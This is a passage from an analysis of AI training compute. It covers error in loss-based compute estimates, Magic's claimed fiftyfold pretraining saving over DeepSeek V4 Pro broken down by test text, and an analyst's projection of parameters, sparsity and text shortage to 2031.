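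The choice of minimum matters less over a shorter distance. Microsoft's figure of 0.819 corresponds to 14 times GPT-4's compute if the minimum is zero and 29 times if it is 0.65.

Rounding also adds error. OpenAI gives the losses to two decimal places, so 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995. If the minimum loss is zero, rounding in the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 figures alone means the 90x estimate could be anywhere from about 50x to 190x.

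The fit also assumes that extra FLOP produced all of GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, although GPT-4 had better methods and data. If the better methods were equivalent to doubling the compute, the improvement would have taken 16 times more effective compute instead of eight, and loss would fall more slowly with each order of magnitude. Reducing loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would then take about 380 times more effective compute, even if the minimum loss were zero.

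OpenAI has not said how much compute the 0.76 model took. If it took about as much as Astra (43 to 48 times GPT-4's total), the table would leave a factor of 2 to 18 unexplained. Better data and methods are the obvious candidates. If the tokenizer changed and the losses were not corrected for it, the unexplained factor would be larger, because the real improvement over GPT-4 would be greater than the drop from 0.91 to 0.76.

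### Magic's claim of a fiftyfold saving

Two developers' methods are easier to compare when their models are scored on the same test and their training compute is known, as in Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). Magic, a start-up that builds programming models, claims to have matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about 50 times less compute. It says the run used about 1.6e23 FLOP, half of GPT-3's total, and cost $0.5 million. A model from a run ten times larger then beat every open model Magic tested.

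A factor of 50 is 1.7 orders of magnitude, as much as the increase in raw compute from GPT-4 to Astra. Better methods would take about three and a half years to save that much compute at Epoch AI's central rate of 3x a year.

The saving depends heavily on the kind of text:

| Test text | Saving compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| Private code | 48x |
| Research papers, all subjects | 45x |
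| Research papers in mathematics | 21x |
| Research papers in physics | 29x |
| Research papers in engineering | 48x |
| Research papers in computer science | 120x |
| Worked solutions to maths problems | 127x |

The largest figure is six times the smallest, although they all compare Magic's method with the same DeepSeek model. Part of the saving probably comes from Magic's choice of training data. The company wants to automate programming and AI research, and says it gave less weight to subjects such as local news, sport and facts about famous people. DeepSeek's model has to cover those too, so a developer who wanted a general model could not count on the full 50x.

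To avoid testing its model on text the model had already seen, Magic used its own code, private code bought from other start-ups, and recent papers with few citations. It also removed test documents that shared a 96-character stretch with the training data. It reported results in bits per byte, which allows for different tokenizers. But Magic chose the tests and ran its own model on them. The hosting company Fireworks checked only the open models' scores, and confirmed that Magic had not understated those models' performance. Nobody outside Magic has confirmed the scores or the compute of Magic's own model.

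The advantage over the best closed models is probably smaller. Magic cites figures suggesting that Kimi K3, a newer open model, is 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, and that Meta's Muse Spark is 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2. Magic claims a 31-fold saving over Kimi K2 on private code. If the cited figures apply to code, the saving would be 12-fold over Kimi K3 and 9-fold over Muse Spark. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not release their pretrained models, so Magic could not test them.

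### A projection to 2031

The analyst who thinks OpenAI reused its GPT-4o model has also projected how big models could get by 2031. The projection starts from 1.3e27 FLOP in 2026, which is a guess at the compute used to train Anthropic's Mythos 5 and is slightly above the estimate for Astra. Sparsity is a model's total number of parameters divided by the number it uses for each token.

| | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
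|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | 1.3e27 | 2e28 | 2.2e29 |
| Total parameters | 10 trillion | 240 trillion | 1,400 trillion |
| Sparsity | 8 | 30 | 30 |
| Parameters used for each token | 1.3 trillion | 7.9 trillion | 47 trillion |
| Text needed relative to distinct text available | Enough text | 4.5x | 15x |
| Increase in raw compute | – | 15x | 11x |
| Increase in effective compute | – | About 20x | About 7x |

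The model for 2031 would use slightly more than the 2e29 FLOP that Epoch AI had thought feasible by 2030.

Memory limits the total number of parameters. To generate text, a chip has to read the model's parameters from its memory again and again, and a model spread over several racks of chips has to read them one rack after another. The analyst wanted 80 tokens a second and assumed that the model could produce three tokens on each pass, which allows 37.5 milliseconds per pass. If parameters fill half the memory and the model is spread over n racks,

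time per pass = (n + 1) ÷ 2 × time to read one rack's memory

Reading all the memory in one Nvidia GB200 rack takes 24 milliseconds. Two racks take 36 milliseconds and three take 48, which is too slow. Two racks hold about 27 trillion parameters at 4 bits per parameter. Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips read their memory in about 13 milliseconds, which makes much larger models practical.

Raising sparsity lets a developer use that memory without increasing the compute spent on each token. By the analyst's reading of published experiments, a model with a sparsity of 8 performs about as well as one that uses all its parameters and is trained with three times the compute. At a sparsity of 30, the multiple is about six. Moving from 8 to 30 between 2026 and 2028 therefore doubles effective compute. Sparsity stays at 30 after that, so it provides no further gain.

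The shortage of text also grows. Sparse models need more text for each active parameter. The analyst assumes an ideal ratio of 240 tokens per active parameter at a sparsity of 30, compared with Chinchilla's 20. At the higher ratio, the 2028 run should use about 900 trillion tokens, but the projection implies that only about 200 trillion distinct tokens would be available.

The analyst splits this 4.5-fold shortfall evenly between a larger model and repeated text, using its square root, 2.1. The developer makes the model 2.1 times larger than the ideal and trains it on 2.1 times fewer tokens, which keeps the total compute the same. The run still needs about 420 trillion tokens, so the developer uses each text about twice, and a model learns less from repeated text than from new text. In 2031 the shortfall is 15-fold and its square root is 3.9, so the model is almost four times larger than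 the ideal and the developer uses each text about four times.

These two effects explain why the analyst values the later step less. From 2026 to 2028, a 15-fold increase in FLOP and the doubling from sparsity would together increase effective compute 30x, but the shortage of text reduces this to perhaps 20x, or 1.3 orders of magnitude. From 2028 to 2031, raw compute grows almost as much, but the analyst expects a gain of about 0.9 orders of magnitude, about 1.5 times smaller. The later step also takes three years instead of two, so effective compute grows by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.65 in the earlier step.

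The projection leaves out new methods, which the analyst says could appear at any time. If Magic's saving were real and held at the largest scale, it would matter more than either step. The analyst also acknowledges that very large models might have advantages that their loss does not reflect.

The supply of text is the most uncertain input. One reader objected that nobody outside the leading companies knows how much they have, and that images, video and code collected from users could add a great deal. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 500 trillion tokens on the indexed web was 2.5 times the amount implied here. With that much usable text, the shortfall would be 1.8x in 2028 and 6x in 2031, and the later step would lose less of its value. The same reader cited newer experiments suggesting that the ideal number of tokens per parameter rises as training runs grow, which would worsen the shortage,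 but those experiments used at most 3e21 FLOP, almost eight orders of magnitude less than the run projected for 2031.
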